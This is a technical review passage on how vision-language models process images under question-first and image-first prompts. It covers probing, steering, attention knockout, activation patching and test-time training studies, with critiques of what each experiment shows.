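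Liu and colleagues measured how much information about artistic style a model leaves unused by comparing its answers with answers computed from its own image values. In the Art Style part of BLINK, the model sees a reference picture and must choose which of two others shares its style. The researchers averaged the image values for each picture and chose the candidate whose average was more similar to that of the reference. The model answered 53.8% of the 234 questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Only the image values gave the correct answer on another 33.3%, and only the model did on 6.0%.

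Some of that 33.3% must be luck, because each question had two candidates and a coin toss would have been right on half of the 46.2% that the model got wrong, or about 23% of all questions. But the figures imply that the image values were right on 81% of all questions, far above chance. The comparison method had one advantage, because the researchers had already decided what to compare. The model had to work out from the question that style mattered, extract it from each picture and turn the comparison into a choice. The gap was smaller on two other tasks. The image values were right and the model wrong on 18.5% of BLINK's visual similarity questions, and on 7.5% of questions that involved matching points between two images.

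Better selection can recover some of this information. In *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with an added penalty that grows as the share of image attention on the relevant region shrinks. They applied it to 3% to 15% of heads, chosen because those heads already attended to the right areas. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 65.3 to 69.3 on MMVP, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 64.0. The average gain across models and benchmarks was about 3%, and guiding only the selected heads worked better than guiding all of them. Fine-tuning can change more than attention, so the gain may not come from selection alone, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning makes extra training an unlikely explanation.

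## How a question placed before the image changes the image representations

The causal mask lets image tokens attend to a question that comes before them. But almost any text placed before an image changes its token representations slightly, so a difference alone proves very little. It is harder to determine whether the change relates to what the question asks and whether the model's answer depends on that change.

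Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the text matters by placing short texts before images and evaluating the value vectors of the image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision 7B on three tasks that need no written answer. The first was to find the object that a phrase describes. They compared the phrase's vector with the value vector of every patch and took the highest-scoring patches as the object's region. The second was to match points between two pictures of the same kind of object, and the third was to divide driving scenes into regions by object category.

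The relevant text was a caption for the first task, the name of the object for the second, and a sentence giving the time of day and type of road for the third. The controls were an unrelated sentence about croissants and tea, and a wrong object name or setting. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Text before the image | Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | Matching points (SPair71K) | Driving scenes: city street, day | Driving scenes: highway, night |
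|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong name or setting | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Only relevant text raised the scores, and it did so in every column, so the gains did not come from simply having text before the image. The effect was clearest for the night-time highway scenes, where naming the correct setting raised the score by 4.8 points and describing a daytime city street lowered it by 1.3. The other gains were 0.7 points or less and are weak evidence on their own, because each score comes from the best of all the model's heads and layers.

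The scores also do not show how the vectors changed. The word "highway" might have sharpened the outlines of dark cars, or it might have shifted every patch towards categories that are common on highways. Liu and colleagues scored value vectors, not the model's answers, so their results do not show that the model would have answered questions better.

### Marks on the objects in question

Song and colleagues examined what changes in the image tokens and whether the model's answers depend on those changes. They placed the prompt before the image, reported their main results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and repeated the main experiments on InternVL3-8B. Most of their images were synthetic and contained three shapes that all differed in colour and outline, each covering a four-by-four block of image tokens.

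Their prompts came from three tasks. In the counting task, the model had to say how many shapes had some attribute, such as being red. In the yes/no task, it had to say whether the image contained, for example, a circle. In the spatial task, it had to identify an object by its position, as in "What shapes are above the green square?" The researchers call an object that fits the question a referent. For the spatial task, they left the landmark (here the green square) out of the comparison, so the probe had to tell the referent from the third object.

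For each layer and task, the researchers trained a linear probe on an object's image tokens to tell referents from other objects. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they replaced the task with one of their control prompts, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probes could not identify the referents from the pictures alone.

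In the counting and yes/no tasks, the prompt names an attribute of the referent, so a probe could succeed by detecting that an object matches a word in the prompt, whether or not the object matters for the answer. The spatial task avoids this problem because its prompt describes only the landmark, but it may allow a different shortcut. When the prompt contains "above", an object near the top of the image is more likely to be the referent, so its tokens could combine that word with their own position without using the landmark. The control prompts would not reveal this, since they contain no such word. The causal mask makes the shortcut plausible. Image tokens run row by row, so inside the language model a higher object's tokens cannot attend to a lower landmark, and they can get information about it only through the vision encoder. Separate results for "above" and "below" would help show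 whether the tokens rely on this shortcut.

To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues built a steering vector for each task and layer. They ran each image with two prompts, such as one about red shapes and one about blue shapes, so that a red heart was the referent under only one of them. Averaging the resulting differences in representation over many images cancels much of what is specific to one object or image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, some pairs used negation instead ("circle" and "not circle"). In InternVL3-8B, the vectors for counting and yes/no worked poorly when negation pairs were included, so the researchers left those pairs out.

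They then added the vector to an object's tokens, or subtracted it from them, across 15 consecutive layers. If an image contains one green shape, subtracting the vector from that shape's tokens should change the model's count of green shapes from 1 to 0. Adding it to the tokens of a shape of another colour should change the count to 2. In the spatial task, they added the vector to the wrong object's tokens and subtracted it from the right object's, which should make the model name the wrong object.

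The researchers tried this on 1,000 examples that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The answer changed as intended in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all cases in the other two tasks. Random vectors did worse, but strong ones sometimes turned a 1 into a 0 or a "yes" into a "no", which any damage to an object's tokens can do. Song and colleagues therefore kept the strength below the level at which random vectors began to work. Turning a 1 into a 2, or making the model name a different shape, is better evidence because damage alone is unlikely to do it.

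Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, although the spatial vector did not transfer well to counting. This suggests that the tasks at least partly share a representation that marks an object as relevant, which the researchers call a reference representation. They acknowledge that the lower success rate on counting suggests the model also uses other information for that task.

The synthetic vectors also worked on 100 photographs. In one case, the prompt asked for the objects to the left of a bottle. After the researchers moved the mark from the correct object to one on the other side, the model answered with a wine glass. They chose photographs with at most four objects, all different and well separated, so cluttered scenes remain untested. They used the photographs only for steering, which is weaker evidence that a question normally adds the mark to real scenes.

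### Stronger shapes, weaker colours

A question might also change how strongly the image tokens represent an object's colour or shape, an effect that Song and colleagues call attribute modulation. To measure it, they defined a concept vector for each colour and shape. For an attribute a, such as red,

V(a) = (μ(a) − μ) / ‖μ(a) − μ‖,

where μ(a) is the average representation of all objects with that attribute, and μ is the average over all objects. They computed these averages from 1,000 images with no text in front. The projection of an object onto V(a) is the dot product of its tokens with the concept vector, averaged over its 16 tokens. A higher projection means that the tokens represent the attribute more strongly.

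This example uses invented numbers, with one token per object and two dimensions. If red objects average (5, 3) and all objects average (2, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives V(red) = (0.6, 0.8). A red cup with the vector (4, 2) has a projection onto V(red) of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. If a question about colour moves the vector to (4, 3), the projection rises to 4.8. A move of the same length to (4.8, 1.4) would leave the projection at 4.0 because that move is at right angles to V(red).

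The researchers first compared a prompt telling the model to focus on each object's shape with one telling it to focus on each object's colour. Their baseline was a prompt that only listed the objects. Averaged over 5,000 images, the shape prompt mainly raised the projection onto each object's own shape, and the colour prompt mainly raised the projection onto its own colour. The effect was stronger for shape.

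Song and colleagues also measured projections onto shapes and colours that did not appear in the image. Compared with the colour prompt, the shape prompt lowered the projections onto absent shapes and raised those onto absent colours. They interpret this as active suppression of the attributes the prompt did not select. A simpler mechanism, rescaling, could produce the same pattern without a separate suppression step. Concept vectors measure differences from the average object, so a circle tends to have a positive projection onto "circle" and negative ones onto other shapes. If the shape prompt stretches all differences in shape and shrinks all differences in colour, the projection onto the true shape rises and those onto absent shapes fall, while the projection onto the true colour falls and those onto absent colours rise.

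Prompts that select an object can have a similar effect even when they name none of its attributes. The researchers made images of two overlapping shapes and used prompts such as "Describe only the shape that is in front of another shape." This raised the projections onto the colour and shape of the front object, and asking about the shape behind did the same for the back object. Projections onto absent attributes stayed near zero. The prompts name no specific colour or shape, so the change cannot come from copying their words. But the measurement covers all image tokens together, so it does not show whether the change occurred in the selected object's tokens.

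In the spatial task, Song and colleagues asked about the object to the left of a blue square and then about the one to its right, and measured how each object's own tokens differed between the two questions. In late layers, an object's projections onto its own colour and shape were clearly higher when the question referred to it, while its projections onto absent attributes changed much less.

This happens several layers after the probe can first identify the referent. The researchers suggest that the model marks the relevant object in the middle layers and then sharpens its attributes. The order fits that account, but the question could also cause each effect separately. To test whether the mark causes the sharpening, one could add the reference vector in the middle layers and check whether the object's colour projection then rises in later layers.

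### Freezing an object's tokens

To test whether answers depend on attribute modulation, Song and colleagues froze the referent's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that their vectors stopped changing while the rest of the model ran as usual. They then measured the logit gap, which is the model's score for the referent's colour or shape minus its score for the other object's. Freezing reduced the gap for both attributes at every starting layer they tried, including late ones. A smaller gap means less confidence in the right answer, though the model may still give that answer.

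Freezing doesn't isolate attribute modulation, because it stops all further processing of those tokens, including some that would happen whatever the question was. The remaining layers also receive less processed vectors than they normally would, which could lower confidence for reasons unrelated to the question.

Research on making models faster suggests how much this ordinary processing matters. In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the layers of LLaVA models by how much the output changed when they froze all image tokens in that layer, then froze the tokens in the layers where the output changed least. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 99.0% of its average benchmark performance with image tokens frozen in 19 of its 32 layers, and 92.2% with them frozen in 24.

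Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, replaced the image tokens at a late layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with those from an earlier layer and let the model continue. The captions kept almost the same meaning even when the two layers were far apart, and LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B behaved similarly. Removing the image tokens altogether harmed the captions much more, especially in early layers. The model evidently still needed access to the image tokens, even if they needed little further processing.

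These findings make it less likely that lost routine processing explains the whole drop in the logit gap, but they don't rule it out. A logit gap can shrink without changing a benchmark score or the meaning of a caption. Also, Yuan and colleagues chose the layers where freezing did the least harm, while Song and colleagues froze the referent in every layer after the starting point.

A useful control would be to freeze the same object with the question placed after the image, where the question cannot recode it. Any drop in the logit gap would then be due to freezing alone. A more selective experiment would keep all layers running and change only the referent's projection onto its colour vector, setting that projection to its value when the question asks about the other object.

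In one experiment, Song and colleagues changed only one direction, adding concept vectors of varying strength to the tokens of either the referent or the other object. The logit gap widened when they added the queried attribute and narrowed when they subtracted it. The effect was much larger at the referent's position, particularly in late layers. This shows that the answer depends on how those tokens represent colour and shape. As with other steering experiments, it does not show how much the change the question itself causes contributes to the answer. Selective reading would also make the referent's position more influential, since later tokens would draw mainly on that object whether or not the question had changed its representation.

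### The same image under two questions

Abhinandan and colleagues compared image tokens at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B with those of the same image shown alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.91 when only a system prompt preceded the image and 0.86 when the question did as well. In the most affected patches it fell to 0.62. Much of the average shift therefore came from the system prompt, which contains no information about the image.

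Comparing two questions removes that effect. The researchers used a photograph of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat, and asked either "What sport is on TV?" or "What is the cat doing?" With the image first, the similarity between corresponding image tokens was 1.000 in every layer, as the causal mask requires. With the question first, it fell with depth to 0.825 at the last layer. However, no later layer can draw on the last layer's image tokens, so the answer can use only those from earlier layers, where the difference is smaller.

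Logit-lens readings changed too. In another photograph, patches that had given words such as "boy" and "running" gave "ahead" and "chase" after a question about whether an adult was chasing a child. Abhinandan and colleagues interpret this as the question steering perception towards relevant concepts. However, "chase" could also come from the question's wording. Asking about an action that the picture does not show would help to separate these explanations. If the patches still gave words for that action, the readings would reflect the prompt rather than better perception of the image.

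In the living-room photograph, the logit lens at layer 28 gave words about cats 8.6 times as much total probability inside the cat's box as outside it, and words about sport or television 5.4 times as much inside the television's box as outside it. When the question came first, changing it altered the probabilities in both boxes. The direction of the change was unstable, so the researchers reported only its size, and the result does not establish that asking about the cat makes its patches more cat-like.

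### A diffuse shift or a mark on one object?

Abhinandan and colleagues did not find that the cat's patches changed most when the question was about the cat, a pattern one might expect if a question marks the relevant object. For each question, they subtracted the image-only vectors from the question-first vectors. The resulting changes were 92% to 96% the same for both questions, and maps of how much each patch changed were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

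A few extreme values distorted the raw maps, so the researchers rescaled every dimension and removed the part that both questions shared. The remainder was still spread across the image. They call the result suggestive because it rests on one image. They add that Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into several layers of the language model, which could blur a local change.

Song and colleagues could still find object-specific marks, because a small change in one direction barely affects the total change in a long vector. Suppose that asking about the cat changes the image tokens in three ways:

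- Every patch moves by 30 units in the same direction because there is a question at all.
- Every patch also moves by 10 units in a direction that depends on the question's wording and on the patch.
- The cat's patches alone gain a mark of 5 units.

If the three changes are at right angles, an ordinary patch moves √(30² + 10²) ≈ 31.6 units and a patch on the cat moves √(30² + 10² + 5²) ≈ 32.0, only about 1% more. Even without the shared 30 units, they move 10 and 11.2 units, a difference that normal variation between patches could easily hide. But a probe along the direction of the mark gives 5 for cat patches and 0 for all others. If typical variation in that direction is about 1 unit, the probe can separate the two groups almost perfectly.

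Averaging also makes the mark easier to find. In a map of one photograph, the patch-dependent part is 10 units and the mark is 5. If the patch-dependent part points in unrelated directions in different images, averaging over 1,000 images shrinks it to about 0.3, while the mark stays at 5.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) demonstrated a further weakness of cosine similarity in text models. In the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, one to five dimensions largely determined how similar two vectors appeared. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. Yet the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the models' predictions most when individually set to zero. A value such as 0.825 may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful information differs between two runs.

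The same caution applies to methods that compare whole patterns of similarity. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks in which one feature carries much more variance than another with a similar role in the computation, so analyses based on variance overstate the first feature's importance. Song and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind between shape and colour. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 36 single objects, one for every combination of six colours and six shapes, and compared the similarities between their image tokens. Shape explained these similarities better than colour even when the prompt asked for the colour. Asking for the colour did make colour explain more and shape less, so the prompt's influence was visible only in this change.

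The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but nobody has yet shown that both patterns occur in the same model and images. The object-specific probe results come from synthetic shapes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, while the diffuse maps come from a single photograph in Qwen3-VL-8B. Applying the reference probe to Qwen3-VL-8B, with many photographs and pairs of questions, would test this directly.

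### Shifts, stretches and mixing

To describe the effect of a prompt, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how simple a rule could turn a model's vectors under one prompt into its vectors under another. They studied three VLMs (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and three text models. They showed each VLM 1,000 to 1,920 images under pairs of prompts, such as a question about the scene and one about the artistic style. They recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, fitted several kinds of map from the first prompt's vectors to the second's, and tested the maps on held-out images.

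The simplest map, a translation, adds the same vector to every image's representation:

f(x) = x + b.

The most general linear one, an affine map, also multiplies by a matrix M:

f(x) = b + (x − a)M.

The matrix can rotate the vectors, stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them. The researchers also fitted intermediate maps that allowed only rotation, reflection and scaling, and a small neural network to capture anything nonlinear.

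Translation accounted for the largest share of the change. But it shifts all image representations by the same amount, so it cannot bring pictures with the same style closer together. The affine map was the first to come close to the grouping that the second prompt produced, and the neural network improved on it only slightly. These comparisons pool the VLMs with the text models.

The researchers also inserted the mapped vectors into the model and let it finish its answer. In one set of examples, LLaVA-OneVision-7B received a photograph with the question "What is the capital of France?" and answered "Paris". The researchers then applied maps towards "How many people are in this image?" at layer 22 of 28. With a translation, the model answered "two" for almost every photograph, so the translation changed the task but supplied little information about the particular image. With the affine map,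 the model's answer matched the one it gave with the counting prompt's true vector in five of the seven published examples.

Some of the change depended on wording rather than meaning. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps in LLaVA-OneVision-7B with paraphrases of the style question, the maps' predictions of the vectors for the original question were good mainly in the deeper layers. A comparison of only two questions, like the one about the television and the cat, could therefore mix the effect of wording with the effect of what the model has to find.

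These results do not show that the prompts recoded the images, because the last token can draw on both the prompt and the image, and its vector would change even if every image token stayed the same. The maps can still describe recoding precisely. The reference vector translates only one object's tokens, while stretching the differences in shape requires more than a translation. Fitting the same maps to the image tokens of question-first prompts, separately for referents and other objects, would show how much of the question's effect is shared by all patches and how much depends on each patch's content.

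## Why placing the question first lowers accuracy

Placing the question before the image usually lowers accuracy, even though only this order lets the question change the image tokens, which could help the model pick out what matters. Abhinandan and colleagues call this the question-first paradox and attribute it to the model's poor access to the question when it answers. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, trace the problem to a narrow band of middle layers. Experiments that repeat the question or the image suggest that neither explanation is complete.

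### The size of the gap

Abhinandan and colleagues tested five models on POPE and two harder benchmarks, NaturalBench and Winoground. Each NaturalBench group pairs two images with two questions, and the model gets credit only if it answers all four pairs correctly. Winoground, also scored by group, tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in a different order. The gap in the table is image-first accuracy minus question-first accuracy, in percentage points.

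| Model | NaturalBench, image first | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench gap | POPE gap | Winoground gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 27.0 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 27.6 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6 | 23.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Scoring by group magnifies the difference. On individual image-question combinations from NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.2% with the image first and 75.3% with the question first, a gap of 3.9 points compared with 8.1 under group scoring. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first, so it scored 50% on POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes", and 0% on the grouped benchmarks.

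Gupta and Gandelsman used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, whose questions require the image; RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes; and AI2D, which covers science diagrams. Across these benchmarks, placing the question first lowered accuracy by 19.1 to 26.1 points for InternVL2-8B, 7.8 to 16.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.1 to 19.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On MMStar, InternVL2-8B fell from 61.6% to 35.5%, not far above the 29.2% it scored without any image. The model could have failed to use either the image or the question, since both failures would leave it doing little better than guessing.

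Gemma-3-27B was the only exception among the five models in the table. It was also the largest and the only one whose image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so either property might explain the exception. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on both explanations. Across 12 benchmarks, putting the question first lowered Gemma-3-27B's score by 4.2 points on average, more than the 2.5 and 2.6 points that the 4B and 12B versions lost. The loss did shrink with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 6.3 points at 3B to 2.3 at 72B. The result for Gemma-3-27B depends heavily on the benchmark. It lost 8.6 points on MMStar but gained 1.5 on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures.

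Frontier models are also sensitive to input order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 frontier and open-weight models on five kinds of reordering, one of which rearranged text and images. Even the most consistent model changed its answer in 13.4% of trials.

### Does the answer position have access to the question?

When the question comes first, hundreds of image tokens separate it from the answer position. Abhinandan and colleagues argue that the answer position therefore barely attends to the question, and that the model gives an answer suggested by the image.

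The measurements come from Qwen3-VL-8B on 150 yes/no items from NaturalBench. Attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with the image first. Attention to the image peaked at 0.237 with the question first and 0.094 with the image first. According to the logit lens, the correct answer's final probability was 0.14 in question-first prompts and 0.85 in image-first prompts. The model committed early to a wrong answer in 41% of question-first cases and 2% of image-first cases.

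However, the researchers chose these items because the model got them wrong with the question first and right with the image first. On a yes/no item, a wrong answer means that the correct one had the lower probability, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.85 mostly follows from how they chose the sample. This selection does not determine the attention peaks in the same way, but it may exaggerate the difference between them. Attention weights can also be large without having much influence, as attention sinks show. Abhinandan and colleagues describe the curves as illustrative and base their causal claim on an attention knockout.

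The knockout experiment used 250 yes/no items, not selected by outcome, and blocked one link at a time in all 36 layers.

| Link blocked from the answer position | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| To the question (change in points) | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| To the image (change in points) | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| To random text (change in points) | +0.4 | −0.8 |

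The two large drops are statistically significant, so the order changes which direct links the answer depends on. But the accuracy gap that the knockout is supposed to explain barely appears in this sample. Without blocking, the two orders differ by 1.2 points, or three items out of 250.

The table also allows another interpretation, because in both orders the answer position depended on what came just before it and could do without direct access to what came earlier. When the question comes first, the image tokens could pass on its content, just as the question tokens pass on visual information when the image comes first. Since accuracy can be good even with weak direct access to the earlier part of the prompt, weak access can't explain the gap by itself. One would still need to know why image tokens pass on the question less well than question tokens pass on the image.

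Abhinandan and colleagues also varied the distance between question and answer by changing the resolution of 916 images. As their account predicts, the gap grew from 5 points with 64 image tokens to 8 points with 324, but it then levelled off. Beyond that point, question-first accuracy kept rising even though the question was further from the answer. Resolution is an imperfect test of distance because more tokens also make the picture clearer.

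### Distance from the answer, or position after an image?

Prompts that repeat the question or the image can distinguish between these possibilities. The simplest, question echoing, puts the question both before and after the image. Image echoing gives the model the image and question, then repeats both. The next table gives NaturalBench scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, and its middle columns show where the copies of the question appear.

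| Order of the prompt | Does a question follow an image? | Is a question next to the answer? | Group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | No | No | 27.0 |
| Question, image, image | No | No | 28.1 |
| Image, question | Yes | Yes | 35.1 |
| Question, image, question | Yes | Yes | 35.0 |
| Question, image, question, image | Yes | No | 35.4 |
| Question, image, question, image, question | Yes | Yes | 35.2 |
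| Image, question, image, question | Yes | Yes | 37.4 |

Question echoing closes the accuracy gap for this model. Adding up to 120 padding tokens after the question did not help (accuracy was about 26.6%), and a short cue after the image helped only a little (29.2%). The content of the question evidently has to appear again, and Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that it must be next to the answer.

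One result from the same paper contradicts the explanation that question-first prompts do worse because the image separates the question from the answer. In the order question, image, question, image, a whole image also separates the last question from the answer, yet accuracy is 35.4%, and adding a final question next to the answer makes no difference. All the orders that score 35% or more have a copy of the question somewhere after an image, whether or not that copy is next to the answer.

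Zhang and colleagues found the same in nine open models from three families. The average score was 0.5 points higher with the order image, question, image than with just the image and then the question, even though the second image put the question further from the answer. Their prompts let the models write out some reasoning, which could have restated the question. Such restating can hardly explain the NaturalBench result, because the model could write at most 16 tokens there.

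The model seems to need question tokens that could take in information from an image, so distance is probably not the main obstacle. This fits Testa and colleagues' finding that video information reaches the answer largely through the text tokens.

Image tokens can also hold the information needed to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues gave six models an image, a question, a second copy of the image and the cue "Answer:", and let the cue attend only to itself and the second copy. This restricted prompt achieved 81% to 103% of the full image-first prompt's improvement over the cue alone. In Gemma-3-12B and two MiniCPM models, a plain white image worked about as well as the copy. The white image had no useful picture content, so its tokens must have taken in the relevant information from the earlier image and question.

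### Does the copy before the image help?

Abhinandan and colleagues think that in question echoing, the first copy of the question steers how the model represents the image, and the second makes the question available for the answer. If the steering were useful, echoing should beat a plain image-first prompt, but the results are mixed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two prompts tied on NaturalBench, while echoing scored 37.5% against 31.8% on Winoground. Echoing did slightly worse on POPE, and on VQAv2, where the model writes short answers, it scored 0.821 against 0.834. It raised Gemma-3-27B from 22.6% to 25.3% on NaturalBench, but brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B only about halfway from its question-first score to its image-first score.

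Even where echoing gives the highest accuracy, steering may not be the reason, because the prompt also contains the question twice, and repetition can help even without an image. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated entire text prompts for seven language models. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompts to the same length did not produce this improvement.

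A fair test of steering would therefore compare question echoing with a prompt that puts both copies of the question after the image. Abhinandan and colleagues did not include this control, but Zhang and colleagues did. The table shows their results averaged over six benchmarks. Scores for the same prompt could differ by up to 0.3 points between runs, so differences of that size or smaller may be noise.

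| Order of the prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 67.2 | – | 53.1 |
| Image, question | 68.9 | 67.7 | 54.6 |
| Question, image, question | 67.5 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| Image, question, question | 68.8 | 67.9 | 55.7 |
| Image, image, question, question | 68.6 | 68.5 | 56.2 |
| Image, question, image, question | 69.8 | 68.8 | 56.6 |

In all three models, putting two copies of the question after the image scored roughly one to four points higher than putting one on each side, so the copy before the image seems to have lowered accuracy. In Gemma-3-12B, question echoing scored even lower than putting the question first without repeating it. Poor access to the question cannot explain this, because the echoed question is right next to the answer. Either the changed image tokens were less useful or the unfamiliar prompt disrupted the model in some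 other way.

Placing text before an image can also raise accuracy. When Abhinandan and colleagues moved the system prompt from after the image to before it, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 28.0% to 31.8% on Winoground. Question echoing also has its clearest advantage on Winoground, so it would be the best benchmark for testing both copies of the question after the image.

Image echoing gives the best results in both studies. Zhang and colleagues tested it on nine open and three proprietary models, and each model's average score rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Some newer models gained more, including Gemma-4-E4B with 4.0 points and Qwen3.8-27B with 2.2 to 2.9, depending on how much it reasoned. Echoing makes the prompt about twice as long, which roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to process it.

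The last two rows of the table show how much of this gain may come from recoding. Both prompts contain two images and two questions, but only in the last row can the question affect the second image's tokens. That order scores 0.3 to 1.2 points higher, which suggests that letting the question change the image tokens helps slightly. Extra tokens can also help just by giving the model more positions at which to compute. On seven reasoning benchmarks, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.1 points higher when the second image was blank than when it was a real copy of the first.

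### Copying the final token between orders

Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to look for the layers where the question-first prompt fails. They ran InternVL2-8B on both orders. At one layer of the question-first run, they replaced the final token's vector with the corresponding vector from the image-first run, then let the remaining layers run. They counted how often this corrected the model's answer to questions that only the image-first run had answered correctly. There were 487 such questions in MMStar, 250 in RealWorldQA and 700 in AI2D.

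Patching rarely helped before layer 17, but its success rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then stayed high. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern on MMStar. Gupta and Gandelsman conclude that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

The experiment can't show whether the image tokens cause the error. Suppose the image-first run correctly answers "red" and the question-first run answers "blue". After enough layers, the final token's vector in the image-first run already contains the answer "red". Copying that vector into the question-first run carries the answer over, regardless of the state of that run's image tokens. At the last layer, the patch always changes the answer to "red", because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. At an early layer, the vector does not yet contain the answer, so the remaining layers still have to gather information from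 the question-first tokens.

The curve shows when the image-first run has gathered its answer in the final token. It would look the same if the early question had damaged the image tokens in layer 3, or if those tokens were intact and the final token failed to use them in layer 19. To test the image tokens, one could copy them, instead of the final token, from the image-first run into the question-first run and see whether the answer improves.

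Echoing the question after the image leaves the image tokens the same as in the plain question-first prompt, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later text. On NaturalBench, echoing still brought Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to about their image-first accuracy, so their image tokens must have held most of what the models needed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered only partly, so its image tokens may have become less useful.

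### Training one order to match the other

Gupta and Gandelsman also tried to repair the question-first answers through test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is being used. For each test item, they compared the probabilities that the model gave the possible answers under the two orders. Write p(a) for the probability of answer a with the image first and q(a) for its probability with the question first. The training minimizes

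D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. D is zero when the two orders agree. If the image-first prompt gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.2, and the question-first prompt gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then D ≈ 0.33 with natural logarithms. Each update treats p as fixed and changes the weights to bring q closer to it. The researchers recomputed p after every update, made three to five updates per item depending on the model, and then restored the original weights. They never used the correct answers.

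| Model | Benchmark | Image first (%) | Question first (%) | Question first after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6 | 35.5 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | AI2D | 83.6 | 64.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1 | 45.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.5 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
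| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9 | 44.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI2D | 88.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |

Training raised question-first accuracy in every case, by 4.1 to 26 points. It closed at least 80% of the gap between the two orders, except for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RealWorldQA, where it closed about half. Image-first accuracy also rose, by up to 1.2 points, partly because recomputing the target let both orders improve together. When the researchers kept the initial target for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, question-first accuracy reached only 43.9%.

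Closing the gap this way provides little evidence about its cause, because the training teaches the model to reproduce the answer it gives to the same item when the image comes first. InternVL2-8B still reached 60.9% on MMStar when the target was only its top image-first answer rather than the full set of probabilities. The model may have learned to favour that answer without using the question or the image any better.

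The researchers normally trained only layers 18 to 22, where patching had begun to work, but training other layers worked almost as well. For InternVL2-8B on MMStar, they tried six windows of five layers each, starting between layers 5 and 20, and all six gave a question-first accuracy between 60.7% and 61.7%. On AI2D, question-first accuracy rose from 64.5% to 82.0% with layers 0 to 4, 83.0% with layers 18 to 22, and 80.1% with layers 25 to 31.

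If the training had repaired a fault confined to layers 18 to 20, we would expect it to work much better there than elsewhere. These results don't rule out such a fault, since training earlier layers might prevent it and training later ones might compensate for it. But they do make the success of training the middle layers very weak evidence for it.

### A habit learned in training

Models may do worse with the question first because they have rarely seen that order. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) attributes the preference for image-first prompts largely to training data in which the image usually comes first. Under a causal mask, a model trained on such data learns to combine image and question at the question tokens but gets little training in doing so at the image tokens. This would explain why accuracy recovers when a copy of the question follows an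 image, even if another image separates that copy from the answer.

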